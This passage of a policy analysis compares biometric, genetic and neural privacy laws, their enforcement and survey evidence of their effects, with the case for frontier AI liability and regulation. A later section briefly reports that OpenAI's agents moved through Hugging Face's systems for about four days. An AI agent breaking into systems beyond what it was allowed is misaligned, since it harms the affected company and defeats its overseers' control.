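
### Texas and Washington

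The Texas Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act also requires notice and consent before a company captures a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan for a commercial purpose. Its maximum penalty is five times the highest Illinois figure, but only the attorney general can seek it, and none did for nearly thirteen years.

Texas filed its first biometric lawsuit in February 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, over the same photo feature. By then, Illinois users who had sued over the feature in 2015 had already won their settlement, and Meta had announced in November 2021 that it would shut down the system and delete more than a billion face templates. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion, which the Texas Attorney General described as the largest settlement any single state had ever obtained.

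Google followed a similar path. It settled with Illinois users of Google Photos for $100 million in 2022. Texas sued later that year, and in May 2025 Google agreed to pay the state $1.375 billion. The Texas settlement covered two lawsuits, only one of them about biometric data, according to MediaPost's *Google To Pay $1.375 Billion To Resolve Texas Privacy Battle*, so it is hard to say how much was for face scans. Google admitted no wrongdoing. In Engadget's *Google will pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle data privacy violation lawsuits*, a Google spokesperson says the deal requires no product changes and concerns policies the company dropped long ago.

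Public enforcement in Texas came late, but the two payments together were several times larger than all the Illinois settlements named above. The money went to the state, and the people whose faces the companies had scanned received nothing directly. Private lawyers still received a share, because Texas hired outside firms for the Meta case. Broadband Breakfast's *Texas Finalizes $1.3B Privacy Settlement With Google* reports that the attorney general set up a dedicated privacy team in 2024. That might make future enforcement less dependent on one official's priorities, though two cases in seventeen years are too few to show it.

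Texas has since amended its statute to deal with AI. As of January 2026, a company cannot assume that someone has consented just because their picture is online, unless they posted it themselves. The amendment also exempts the use of biometric data to train AI models, unless someone uses the system to identify a particular person.

Washington passed the weakest of the three laws. Its 2017 statute covers companies that enrol biometric identifiers in a database for a commercial purpose, but it excludes photographs, video and audio recordings and any data generated from them. On a natural reading, this exclusion covers most face recognition, including the Facebook feature behind the largest Illinois and Texas settlements. The statute also broadly exempts security uses, such as preventing shoplifting. The attorney general does not appear to have brought any public cases under it.

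Washington legislated again in 2023 with the My Health My Data Act, which treats biometric data as health data, covers face images from which software can extract an identifying template, and lets individuals sue. Unlike the Illinois act, it sets no fixed damages, so plaintiffs must show that a violation injured their business or property. That is hard for someone whose only complaint is an unauthorised scan. Early lawsuits under the act have mostly concerned other kinds of data.

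### The FTC's cases under general law

The Federal Trade Commission had no biometric statute to enforce, so it relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act. The two cases that best show the reach of Section 5 involved a photo app and a pharmacy chain.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017, it added a feature that used face recognition to group pictures of the same person, and switched it on for everyone. It later told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. According to the commission's complaint, that was true only in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union, where the company had offered a choice since May 2018. Everyone else could not turn the feature off until April 2019. Everalbum also used some customers' photographs to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses, and kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts.

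In the January 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete the photographs, the face data and the algorithms it had built with them. Deleting the algorithms was a new and potentially costly remedy, and the commission obtained it without a new statute. But the company paid nothing, because the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5.

The case is also a small natural experiment, since one company treated customers differently according to where they lived. Everalbum gave a choice to people in Texas and Washington, although neither state had ever enforced its law. The company may have feared penalties, or its lawyers may simply have listed the places with biometric rules. Either way, the unenforced statutes seem to have changed what the company did, at least in those states.

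The commission's case against Rite Aid concerned the accuracy of face recognition. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain used the technology in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of others. Employees stopped and searched one 11-year-old girl. The commission alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, but in December 2023 it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

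General law allowed the commission to address the false accusations themselves, which the Illinois act probably would not have allowed. A shop that obtained written releases could comply with the Illinois rules on collection and still accuse innocent people because its software was bad. The commission could act because general law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. However, it acted eleven years after the programme began and more than three years after it ended. Rite Aid was bankrupt by then, and the customers got no money.

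### Bridges and police cameras in Britain

British courts ruled on police use of face recognition, which the three American statutes barely address. South Wales Police mounted cameras on vans, compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people, and immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, believed the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping in December 2017 and at a protest the following March. He sued with support from the civil liberties group Liberty and lost in the High Court.

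In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three grounds, all of them based on general law:

- Under the right to private life, which the Human Rights Act protects, the rules left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- The force's data protection assessment was inadequate, because it wrongly assumed that the scheme did not infringe that right.
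- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required.

Bridges lost on one important point, as the court accepted that the scheme's benefits justified its small effect on him. It also thought that better local policies could fix the defects without an Act of Parliament. Police forces rewrote their policies and kept scanning, checking nearly 4.7 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024. The judgment made them more careful about watchlists and bias, but did not limit how widely they used the technology.

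In December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework specifically for police use of face recognition and similar technologies. After five years of guidance and policies, officers and the public were left with a mix of human rights, data protection and equality law. Britain had adapted existing law first and considered new law only after gaining some experience of how the police used the cameras. The drawback was that the technology had become routine before Parliament voted on it, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts.

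British data protection law also applies to fingerprint clocks, the subject of many Illinois lawsuits. In February 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. It found that the company could have used less intrusive methods, such as ID cards. The order ended the practice, whereas an Illinois employer can usually continue once its workers have signed a release. However, the British workers received no compensation.

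### The fines on Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social media and sold police a search engine that identifies people from a picture of their face. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a technology-neutral law, treats biometric data as sensitive when someone uses it to identify a person. Several regulators found that Clearview had no lawful basis for collecting faces this way.

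| Regulator | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million, still in dispute in late 2025 |

Clearview's fines in the European Union total €95.7 million, and by late 2025 there was no public sign that it had paid any of them. The company has no office in the EU and argues that the GDPR does not apply to it. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, hoping that the risk of arrest while travelling would pressure them to comply. In Britain, a tribunal cancelled Clearview's fine in 2023 because the company served only foreign law enforcement, but a higher tribunal revived the case in 2025.

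The law covered the conduct, and the regulators understood the technology and acted within a few years. They failed because Clearview and its assets were out of their reach. A domestic customer cannot ignore a fine as easily as a foreign company can. In 2021, for example, Sweden's regulator fined the country's police authority 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview.

American plaintiffs had more success. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the Illinois act in 2020, and in 2022 the company agreed to stop selling its face database to most private businesses nationwide. A separate class action was settled in 2025. Clearview did not have enough money to pay the class, so it promised an amount equal to a 23% stake in the company, which the National Law Review values at about $51.75 million. The victims' payment therefore depended on the success of the business that had copied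 their faces.

### The case against the Illinois act

Industry groups' two main complaints about the Illinois statute are that it enriches lawyers and drives useful products away. *Motion of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2025), filed in the *Clay* appeal, cites Harger's finding that, across eight major settlements, law firms made an average of $11.5 million per case while individuals received an average of $506. Harger works for Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group.

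The comparison makes the fees look worse than they are because it sets a firm's whole fee against one client's share. Lawyers took between 33% and 35% of the fund in the settlements Bradley reviewed, and 15% in the Facebook case. Most of the money was left for class members and administrative costs, which contradicts the Chamber's prediction that lawyers would "reap the vast majority of benefits". A third of a settlement is still a large share for cases that often depend on a missing form.

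The Chamber's claims about the defendants are better supported. About a third of the 83 federal cases pending in 2025 were against small businesses, and plaintiffs had also sued nursing homes, a popcorn maker and a charity. One defendant was a family-owned event company with 29 full-time staff. These employers mostly wanted accurate records and a way to stop workers from clocking in for absent colleagues. Bloomberg Law's *Most Illinois Biometric Privacy Suits Hit Employers, Study Finds* (2023) reports Harger's estimate that 88% of the litigation came from workplace timekeeping. Fensom and colleagues put the share of worker plaintiffs at 58%, but they studied only federal courts, which see more of the large consumer cases. On either figure, the typical defendant was an employer rather than a social media company.

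Some companies did withhold or withdraw products. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognises its owners' faces, in Illinois. In 2018, Google withheld a feature that matched selfies with museum portraits from users in Illinois and Texas. Meta switched off some of its camera filters in both states in 2022, saying that they did not use face recognition but that it wanted to avoid meritless lawsuits. These losses were real but modest, and a company could have kept its product available by asking for a signature. Google withheld the museum feature in Texas four years before the state's attorney general first sued anyone under its biometric law. Measuring the effects on companies more broadly requires statistical studies.

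Defenders of the act reply, largely correctly, that nobody else enforced biometric rules early. Illinois residents sued Facebook seven years before Texas did, and Washington has no known case. The nearest federal equivalent was the commission's $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019, in which misleading statements about face recognition were one allegation among several. But the Illinois act was almost unused for its first seven years, so its private right of action was not enough by itself. Enforcement rose sharply after *Rosenbach* made clear that uninjured people could collect damages.

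Lower damages have reduced the number of suits, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, the first full year after the amendment. The Chamber argued in *Clay* that companies would still have a strong incentive to comply if they owed damages only once per person, and a maximum of $5,000 per worker is a serious sum for most employers. It is not yet known whether compliance has held up with fewer suits.

Many of the class action lawyers turned to an older law. Maatman and Riley describe thousands of suits in 2025 against companies whose websites contain tracking code, many of them under a 1967 California telephone wiretapping statute that provides $5,000 per violation. Courts disagree about whether the statute covers website trackers. In November 2025, a judge let a case against Adidas proceed, although another California judge had rejected similar claims against Converse two months earlier. The wiretapping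 statute was not written for the internet, but it has produced the same kind of mass litigation that critics blame on the Illinois statute. The common factor is a fixed payment per violation, which a legislature can put into a general law as easily as a special one.

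## Statistical studies and surveys: whether the statutes changed behaviour

Court records are a good guide to how often people use a law and what it costs the companies they sue, but they reveal little about its effects on everyone else, such as the employer who drops a question from a form or the patient who refuses a test. Researchers have made a fair start on measuring those effects for genetic information, but have done very little for biometric or neural data.

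### Three kinds of genetic privacy law

The most careful study, Miller and Tucker's *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing* (2015), used a large US government health survey that asked people in 2000, 2005 and 2010 whether they had taken a genetic test for cancer risk. Of the 81,543 people in the sample, only 0.54% (about 440) had.

States passed genetic privacy laws at different times, and Miller and Tucker sorted the laws into three kinds. Consent laws, which 17 states had, require a person's informed consent before anyone tests them or obtains their genetic information. Anti-discrimination laws restrict how employers or insurers use the information. Redisclosure laws let patients control whether holders of their results can pass them on. Twenty-seven states required consent for redisclosure, and five, including Alaska and Florida, defined genetic information as the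 person's property. A state could have all three kinds.

The method compares changes over time. If testing rose by 0.3 percentage points in states whose laws stayed the same, but by only 0.1 points in states that adopted a consent law, the law's estimated effect would be a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. This comparison removes national trends and permanent differences between states. Miller and Tucker also adjusted for people's age, sex, race, insurance and family history of cancer.

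| Kind of state law | Estimated change in the testing rate | Compared with the 0.54% average | Plausible range (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | −0.45 points | −83% | −0.7 to −0.2 |
| Anti-discrimination | +0.08 points | +16% | −0.2 to +0.4 |
| Redisclosure | +0.37 points | +69% | +0.1 to +0.7 |
| General health privacy law that limits disclosure | +0.30 points | +56% | +0.1 to +0.5 |

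Consent laws were associated with much less testing and redisclosure laws with much more. MIT News' *How privacy policies affect genetic testing*, which covers the final version of the study, gives the two percentages the other way round, with an 83% increase under redisclosure laws and a 69% decrease under consent laws. Either the estimates changed or someone swapped the numbers, but the directions are the same.

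Miller and Tucker report that anti-discrimination laws had no effect on testing, but the range in the table is compatible with such a law cutting testing by a third or raising it by two thirds. It would be safer to say that the study could not detect an effect.

The bottom row matters most for the choice between general and special law. General health privacy laws, which do not single out genes, were associated with almost as large an increase in testing as the special redisclosure laws. Miller and Tucker reasonably take the separate effect of the genetic laws as some support for special legislation. But different special laws had opposite effects on testing, and a state that passed only a consent law would have done worse by this measure than one that relied on its general health privacy act.

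### Could something else explain the results?

Growing worry about genetic privacy in some states could have led to both a consent law and a fall in testing. Researchers usually look for this by checking whether testing rates in the two groups of states were already diverging before the laws changed, but three surveys, five years apart, were too few for that.

In other checks by Miller and Tucker, genetic privacy laws had no significant effect on flu shots or HIV tests, as expected if the laws, and not a general change in attitudes to health care, explained the results. States where workers later filed more charges under GINA, the federal genetic discrimination act of 2008, were no more likely to have passed a genetic privacy law. The estimated effect of consent laws was also far larger among the 2,993 people who had refused to answer a question about HIV testing or had not given their full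 name when tested, the people whom a privacy law should affect most.

The redisclosure result is still less certain than the consent result. When Miller and Tucker looked at redisclosure laws alone, the effect was close to zero, and a benefit appeared only after they accounted for consent laws. They suggest that many states had both, so the harm from consent laws hid the benefit of redisclosure laws. This is plausible, but the finding then depends on separating the effects of two kinds of law that often came together.

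Miller and Tucker also looked at hospitals, using annual surveys from 2003 to 2010. Consent laws reduced the share of hospital systems offering genetic testing by about a tenth, perhaps because complying was costly. That drop probably explains only a small part of the fall in testing. Redisclosure laws did not change what hospitals offered, so they concluded that these laws worked by reassuring patients.

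That conclusion holds only if patients knew about the laws, and surveys suggest that few Americans know about even the federal one. Staff may have explained the rules, since Tucker told MIT News that hospital patients receive formal counselling before they agree to a test. Tucker also warned that the findings might not apply to people who buy tests from private companies.

The reassurance may also have been partly misplaced. State consent rules did not stop the sale of 23andMe's genetic data, for example. The study measured how many people took tests, and a law can raise that number without protecting anyone's data.

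### Did GINA change anything measurable?

Congress wanted GINA to stop discrimination and to calm people's fears of it, so that more of them would take genetic tests and join research. Miller and Tucker tested this by treating every state as having an anti-discrimination law in 2010, and again found no significant effect on testing. But on average, 89% of the people in their sample already lived under such a state law, which left little for the federal act to change. Their draft reported no effect from state or federal anti-discrimination laws, but the abstract of the final version, *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing*, reports this only for state laws.

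Simply comparing the years before and after GINA would be worse, because genetic testing was spreading for other reasons. According to *Trends in awareness and uptake of genetic testing*, the share of Americans who had heard of genetic testing rose from 36.6% in 2011 to 81.7% in 2022, and the share who had taken a test rose from 21.4% in 2020 to 35.6% in 2022. GINA had been in force for more than a decade by then, so cheap consumer kits are a more likely cause of the recent rise in testing.

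The same problem affects two surveys of American genetic counsellors, who advise patients about testing. Researchers asked counsellors in 2000 how they would behave if they might have inherited a gene that raises the risk of cancer, and repeated the survey in 2014. *Study protocol*, which describes a project to monitor Australia's limits on life insurers, reports that the 2014 group was more comfortable giving personal details when taking a test. GINA may have helped, but counsellors had also had fourteen more years to get used to testing.

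Nobody appears to have measured whether GINA reduced discrimination by employers or health insurers. This would be hard to do because little discrimination was recorded before the act to compare with. Green, Lautenbach and McGuire (2015), in *GINA, Genetic Discrimination, and Genomic Medicine*, found little evidence that even life insurers, which the act does not cover, were asking for test results. They wondered whether GINA had sent insurers a symbolic message, but insurers may have seen no point in asking while so few customers had been tested.

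### What people know about GINA

A 2010 survey in several states found that fewer than 20% of adults were aware of GINA. In June 2014, Green and colleagues surveyed 1,479 people through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks, and 79% were unfamiliar with the act. After reading a description of it, 30% said they were more worried about discrimination than before. Some may have learned that the act does not cover life insurance, and others may not have thought about discrimination before. The consent laws that Miller and Tucker studied may have put patients off testing in the same way, by drawing attention to the risk.

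*The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act and workplace genetic testing* (Willard, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed survey. It covered 2,000 employed Americans in early 2022, of whom 62.6% were not at all familiar with GINA. This is lower than 79%, but the questions and samples differed, so it may not be an improvement. The average score on a 13-question test about the act was 4.6, and nobody answered every question correctly.

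People who answered wrongly mostly overestimated the law's protections. While 52.4% correctly said that GINA protects people in health insurance, 45.3% wrongly said that it protects them in life insurance, and only 13.3% knew that it does not. The shares answering yes to the two questions are so close that many people were probably guessing from the name of the act. On employment, 37.5% thought the act covered all employers, and 17.8% knew that it did not.

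People who think they know the law are often wrong too. Lenartz, Scherer and colleagues (2021), in *The persistent lack of knowledge and misunderstanding*, surveyed 421 adults. Only 16.2% rated their own knowledge of GINA as high, and 92.6% of that group did not know that it excludes life, disability and long-term care insurance. Prince, Uhlmann and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic testing and insurance implications*, combined two surveys with 1,616 respondents. They had expected some groups to know more, such as people in certain occupations or those who had taken a genetic test, but found few clear differences between otherwise similar respondents.

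Doctors are not always a good source of information about the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA). *Primary Care Physician Experiences with Integrated Population-Scale Genetic Testing* found that 4.3% of the primary care doctors surveyed were very familiar with GINA and 32.9% knew nothing about it. Yet 63.2% felt at least somewhat prepared to discuss discrimination by health insurers with their patients, and 60.3% were worried about such discrimination, which GINA forbids.

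A health insurer has to obey the act whether or not its customers have heard of it, so low awareness does not mean that the act fails to protect people. But awareness matters for enforcement, because the process usually starts when a worker complains. This makes low awareness a more likely explanation for the low number of GINA charges. Green and colleagues add that in some cases the worker had complained only of disability discrimination, and the GINA claim came after investigators found that the employer had asked about family history.

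None of the 13 questions in Willard and colleagues' survey tested whether people knew that an employer normally cannot ask about family medical history, the rule at issue in most of the lawsuits. The survey found that 53% knew an employer could not refuse to hire someone because of family history. So about half of workers might recognise open discrimination as unlawful, but far fewer may object to a question about family history on a medical form.

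### Fear of discrimination

Many people say that fear of discrimination would stop them from taking a genetic test, even where the law already protects them. Adults surveyed by Lenartz and colleagues were fairly likely to say they would decline testing if the results could affect their job or health insurance, the two areas that GINA covers. In *Views and experiences regarding workplace genetic testing*, Blasco, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the same 2022 survey of workers as Willard's group and found that 60.1% of respondents considered it extremely important to be assured that workplace test results would not affect their health insurance.

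People can act differently from how they answer surveys. Of the 400 workers who said their employer offered genetic testing, 60.3% had taken part. The true number of such programmes is uncertain, because an earlier study found that relatively few companies had them, and some respondents may have misunderstood the question. Still, anxiety about insurance evidently did not stop most of these workers from taking part.

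Better evidence comes from people who turned down a real offer. In the MedSeq trial, doctors received patients' full genome sequences. Green and colleagues report that 25% of those who declined to join gave fear of insurance discrimination as their main reason, although the researchers had explained GINA to them. This may not mean the law failed. The results would go into participants' medical records, where a life insurer might see them, and GINA does not cover life insurance, so some of these people may have understood the act well.

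Life insurance is also the main worry in *Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients*, a survey of about 120 counsellors in the United States and other countries. Among them, 77% had at least one patient who refused testing because of life insurance, and 21% had at least one whom an insurer had turned down because of a genetic result. Because these figures count counsellors, they don't measure how common either is among patients. They suggest, however, that some insurers now use test results, which Green's group had seen little sign of a decade earlier. One patient interviewed for *Cancer genetic testing uptake in the primary care setting* called the prospect of losing life cover "actually almost scarier than having cancer".

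Extending the law to life insurance might help, but Canada's 2017 ban suggests that this would not be enough. In *Genetic discrimination in insurance and employment based on personalized risk stratification*, a survey of 3,055 women in Ontario and Quebec, respondents still had little confidence that the legal system would protect them from discrimination by life insurers. Some of that doubt is reasonable, because the ban does not cover family history.

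Areheart and Roberts (2019), in *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy*, accept that GINA may not have eased people's anxiety about medical testing, but argue that it has unappreciated value as a privacy law for employees. The court record supports them, since the Atlas and Dollar General cases were about what employers demanded, regardless of how they meant to use it. GINA has done badly in surveys by the standard Congress set, but it has been useful in court for protecting employees' privacy, a purpose few people had in mind.

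### The missing study of the Illinois biometric act

The Illinois biometric act has led to thousands of lawsuits, but apparently no one has studied its effect on how companies behave. Researchers have instead counted cases. Fensom and colleagues examined federal suits, and Harger looked at 677 filings, 296 in federal courts and 381 in state courts according to Bloomberg Law. Neither study could show how many employers began asking for written consent or stopped using fingerprint clocks because of the act.

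There are examples of withdrawn products but no totals. The think tank ITIF, in *Updates to Illinois Biometric Privacy Law Too Small a Step* (2024), asserts that the act has led companies to limit the technology they offer in Illinois or to leave the state, but gives no figures. *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (2022) also says the act gave companies a reason to switch off features there before anyone sued. Sony's robot dog and Google's museum selfies are examples. These cases cannot show what share of products companies withdrew, or how many they kept after adding a consent form.

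The best evidence that the statutes changed conduct is still that Everalbum treated users differently according to where they lived. Facebook's deletion of its face templates affected far more people, but it followed years of criticism as well as the Illinois settlement, and it applied everywhere, so there is no unaffected group of users for comparison.

A better study could survey employers in Illinois and neighbouring states about fingerprint clocks and consent forms, and compare the two groups before and after the 2019 ruling that uninjured people could sue. The 2024 amendment provides another test. If employers were careful because they feared large damages, compliance in Illinois should slip now that there are fewer suits. The main difficulty is that a national company may use its Illinois consent form in every state, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it is. This is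 a concern because only 40% of the suits Harger counted were against companies based in Illinois.

Vaaler (2024) used the same method to study state laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches. The study found the laws ineffective, possibly because the states set inconsistent standards and too little of the information reached the public. The laws had been in force for years, and many people assumed that they worked. The Illinois act has much stronger penalties, so the finding may not apply to it, but it is a good reason not to assume that a privacy law changes conduct because it looks strict.

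### An audit of brain data policies

For neural data, the only measurement from before the American state laws is an audit by the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigned for them. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) reviewed the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies that sold neurotechnology to consumers online. It appeared in April 2024, the month Colorado passed its law.

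| What the companies' documents included | Companies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A privacy policy that covers the device | 22 |
| Any explicit mention of neural data | 13 |
| A right to withdraw consent, at least in some circumstances | 16 |
| A right to have data deleted | 14 |
| Encryption | 6 |
| A promise to tell customers about a security breach | 5 |
| A statement that the company does not sell data | 4 |

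The audit's headline findings are a little harsher than the documents justify. It concludes that 29 of the 30 companies can share data with third parties, but only 20 had policies that allowed it in some circumstances. One ruled it out, and nine were unclear. The audit also estimates that more than 85% of the companies could sell data, but only two implied that they did, and 24 did not mention the subject. Silence is still a problem for customers, because they have no promise to hold the company to.

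An audit of this kind measures what companies promise, and their actual handling of data may be better or worse. Genser and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at documents and make no claims about what the companies intended. They did test one promise directly by writing to all 30 companies through the contact details each provided, and eleven replied.

The audit also contains some evidence in favour of general law. Companies often gave rights like deletion only to customers in certain places, such as the European Union, whose data protection regulation does not mention brain data. So a technology-neutral law had already changed what some companies promised about brain recordings, at least to Europeans. This fits Determann's argument that general privacy law already covered neural data. It also suggests that companies had not voluntarily extended those rights to everyone else.

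Nobody appears to have repeated the audit since the state laws took effect. In Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026), a team cataloguing devices sold without a prescription described the privacy policies as ambiguous and found that companies still reserved the right to reuse recordings for other purposes. By then, the laws in Colorado, California and Montana were in force. But the team did not publish counts, and its list of devices may differ from the 2024 list, so its findings are only weak evidence that little has changed. A proper repeat would apply the same questions to the same 30 companies and check whether customers in those states now have rights that other Americans lack.

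## How frontier AI risks differ from privacy harms

Legislators wrote the neural, genetic and biometric privacy laws for harms a company does to one person at a time. Frontier AI statutes target events that could kill a hundred people who have never heard of the developer. The two kinds of risk differ in six main ways, four of which favour new law and two of which favour existing law.

### Strangers and rare events

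In most of the privacy cases, the person harmed had dealt with the company as a customer, patient or employee. The statutes therefore rely heavily on consent, which cannot protect anyone from a pathogen that a stranger designed with a model's help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that Governor Newsom requested, similarly notes that people can cut their own risk by quitting smoking or wearing a seat belt, but cannot opt out of AI's effects on a whole society.

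Market pressure to prevent harm is also weaker for frontier AI risks than for privacy harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that companies already have commercial reasons not to hurt their customers, but that the market reinforces liability less when the victims are outsiders. This difference favours new duties that officials can enforce on the public's behalf. Existing law still has some use, because negligence law protects bystanders as well as customers, and a court can stop a public nuisance before anyone dies if it has convincing evidence of the danger.

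Privacy violations are also frequent, which gives courts practice. Illinois judges heard thousands of fingerprint cases, which soon exposed the problem with counting damages per scan. Courts might not hear a case under a rule about catastrophes until after the first catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. It is a version of the Collingridge dilemma between acting too early and acting too late. They argue that evidence can include prediction, since nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. The comparison makes AI forecasting seem more reliable than it is, because experts still disagree about how much a model would help an attacker.

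Catastrophes are rare, so a few years without one cannot show that a statute is working. This favours rules made in advance, especially rules that produce information. For AI's frequent, smaller harms, such as false statements about a person, ordinary lawsuits are probably as suitable as they were for older technologies.

### Evidence inside a few companies

A worker can see a fingerprint scanner, but the public cannot see how a developer tested whether its model could help with biological weapons. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15% for transparency about their models' effects after release.

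In Shavell's framework, a company's better knowledge is a reason to prefer liability, because liability lets the best-informed party choose the precautions. That works only if a court can judge the choice afterwards. Plaintiffs in American courts can demand internal documents, and lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco industry's, so *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, goes too far in calling proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when a few labs hold the records. But the documents come out late, and only if someone has a case to bring.

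The imbalance is a reason to prefer a statute that requires disclosure beforehand, or strict liability, under which victims need not prove what the company should have done. Even under strict liability, victims would have to show that the model caused the harm, which could be difficult if a criminal had used several sources.

### Losses beyond a company's means

The worked example of the trillion-dollar disaster used a hypothetical developer with $50 billion. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover, while many start-ups plausibly could not. His figures date from 2025, when he valued Anthropic at about $60 billion.

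So liability could work at the lower end of what American bills call catastrophic, such as $1 billion of damage, but it still fails at the upper end. When Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). It also warned that such losses might be too large or unfamiliar for insurers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list remote dangers in these filings partly to avoid being sued by shareholders, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely those dangers are. But insurance cover is certainly limited. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*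 (2026) puts OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks at up to $300 million.

Trout thinks the race for market share distorts companies' decisions more than a shortage of assets does, which surprised him. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. This is only his intuition about two people, but if he is right, even a company that can pay for the harm it causes may take too little care, which strengthens the case for rules that apply before harm occurs.

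### Fast change and competition between governments

Rapid change in AI capabilities favours relying on existing law. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that most experts agreed models could not carry out multi-day programming or research projects on their own. Thirteen months later, Hugging Face disclosed the breach by OpenAI's agents. According to CSIS, the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems for most of four days.

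Negligence law does not depend on a list of capabilities that must be kept up to date. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 American ruling that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though this was common practice. Once someone brings a case, a court can therefore require more care than is normal in the industry. A statute could get some of the same flexibility by setting a general duty and letting an agency revise the details.

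Competition between governments also favours existing law, which already applies without any state having to act first. Illinois had little to lose from its biometric privacy act, since most of the companies sued under it were based elsewhere. California could lose more from a new AI law, because it has many of the leading AI developers and the jobs and taxes they bring.

Countries have similar worries about their rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. One lesson is that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic technology, because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Competition makes strict new law less likely, although a statute that covers every company selling in a state does not put local companies at a disadvantage there.

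### Problems that both fields share

Definitions go out of date in both fields. Connecticut's neural data law does not cover a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm, and a frontier AI statute whose coverage depends only on the computing power used in training can miss a capable model. Bommasani and colleagues explain that developers increasingly improve results by using more computing power when a model answers, and can train cheaper models on a stronger model's output. They recommend using training computation as a first filter at most, and letting regulators change both the threshold and the measure itself.

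The harm is also hard to price. If a developer takes a 1% chance of disaster and no disaster happens, nobody has a loss to sue over, just as Emotiv could call Girardi's risks hypothetical. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took no customer data. CSIS reports that the company asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but that figure doesn't measure its losses. Legislatures dealt with this problem in privacy law by fixing damages per violation. For frontier AI, they could penalise a breach of a safety duty whether or not harm followed.

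Legislation often follows a scandal or an attack. Illinois passed its biometric privacy law after Pay By Touch went bankrupt, Britain set up a terrorism insurance pool after bombings in London, and the US did something similar after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Chile's constitutional amendment protecting brain activity is an exception, since no scandal prompted it. A moderate AI incident may therefore do more than years of forecasts to produce a statute, but legislators may also write the statute around that incident.

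### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Companies have often known more than their regulators. Bommasani and colleagues used this history to advise California, without supporting or opposing any bill.

The first case Bommasani and colleagues discuss is internet security. Engineers built the early network for a small, trusted community. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the connected machines, and it compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. He was convicted under a hacking statute passed only two years before the release, but the weaknesses remained when the internet became commercial. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early design choices are hard to reverse, and that courts fill the gap piecemeal when legislators do not act. Because the hacking statute was new, the case is a better argument against relying on punishment afterwards than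 against relying on old law.

Tobacco companies' own research confirmed in the 1950s that smoking was harmful, but the companies publicly encouraged doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. In 1998, the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, for payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The lawsuits recovered far more than any privacy statute has, but the settlement came about forty years after the evidence appeared. Weak federal regulation also overrode stronger state efforts, which is a warning about preemption now that the White House wants to preempt some state AI laws.

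The oil industry's researchers linked carbon dioxide to warming by the late 1960s. ExxonMobil's forecasts later proved 63% to 83% accurate, though the company publicly emphasised uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from these cases that governments should require disclosure and have independent experts check what is disclosed.

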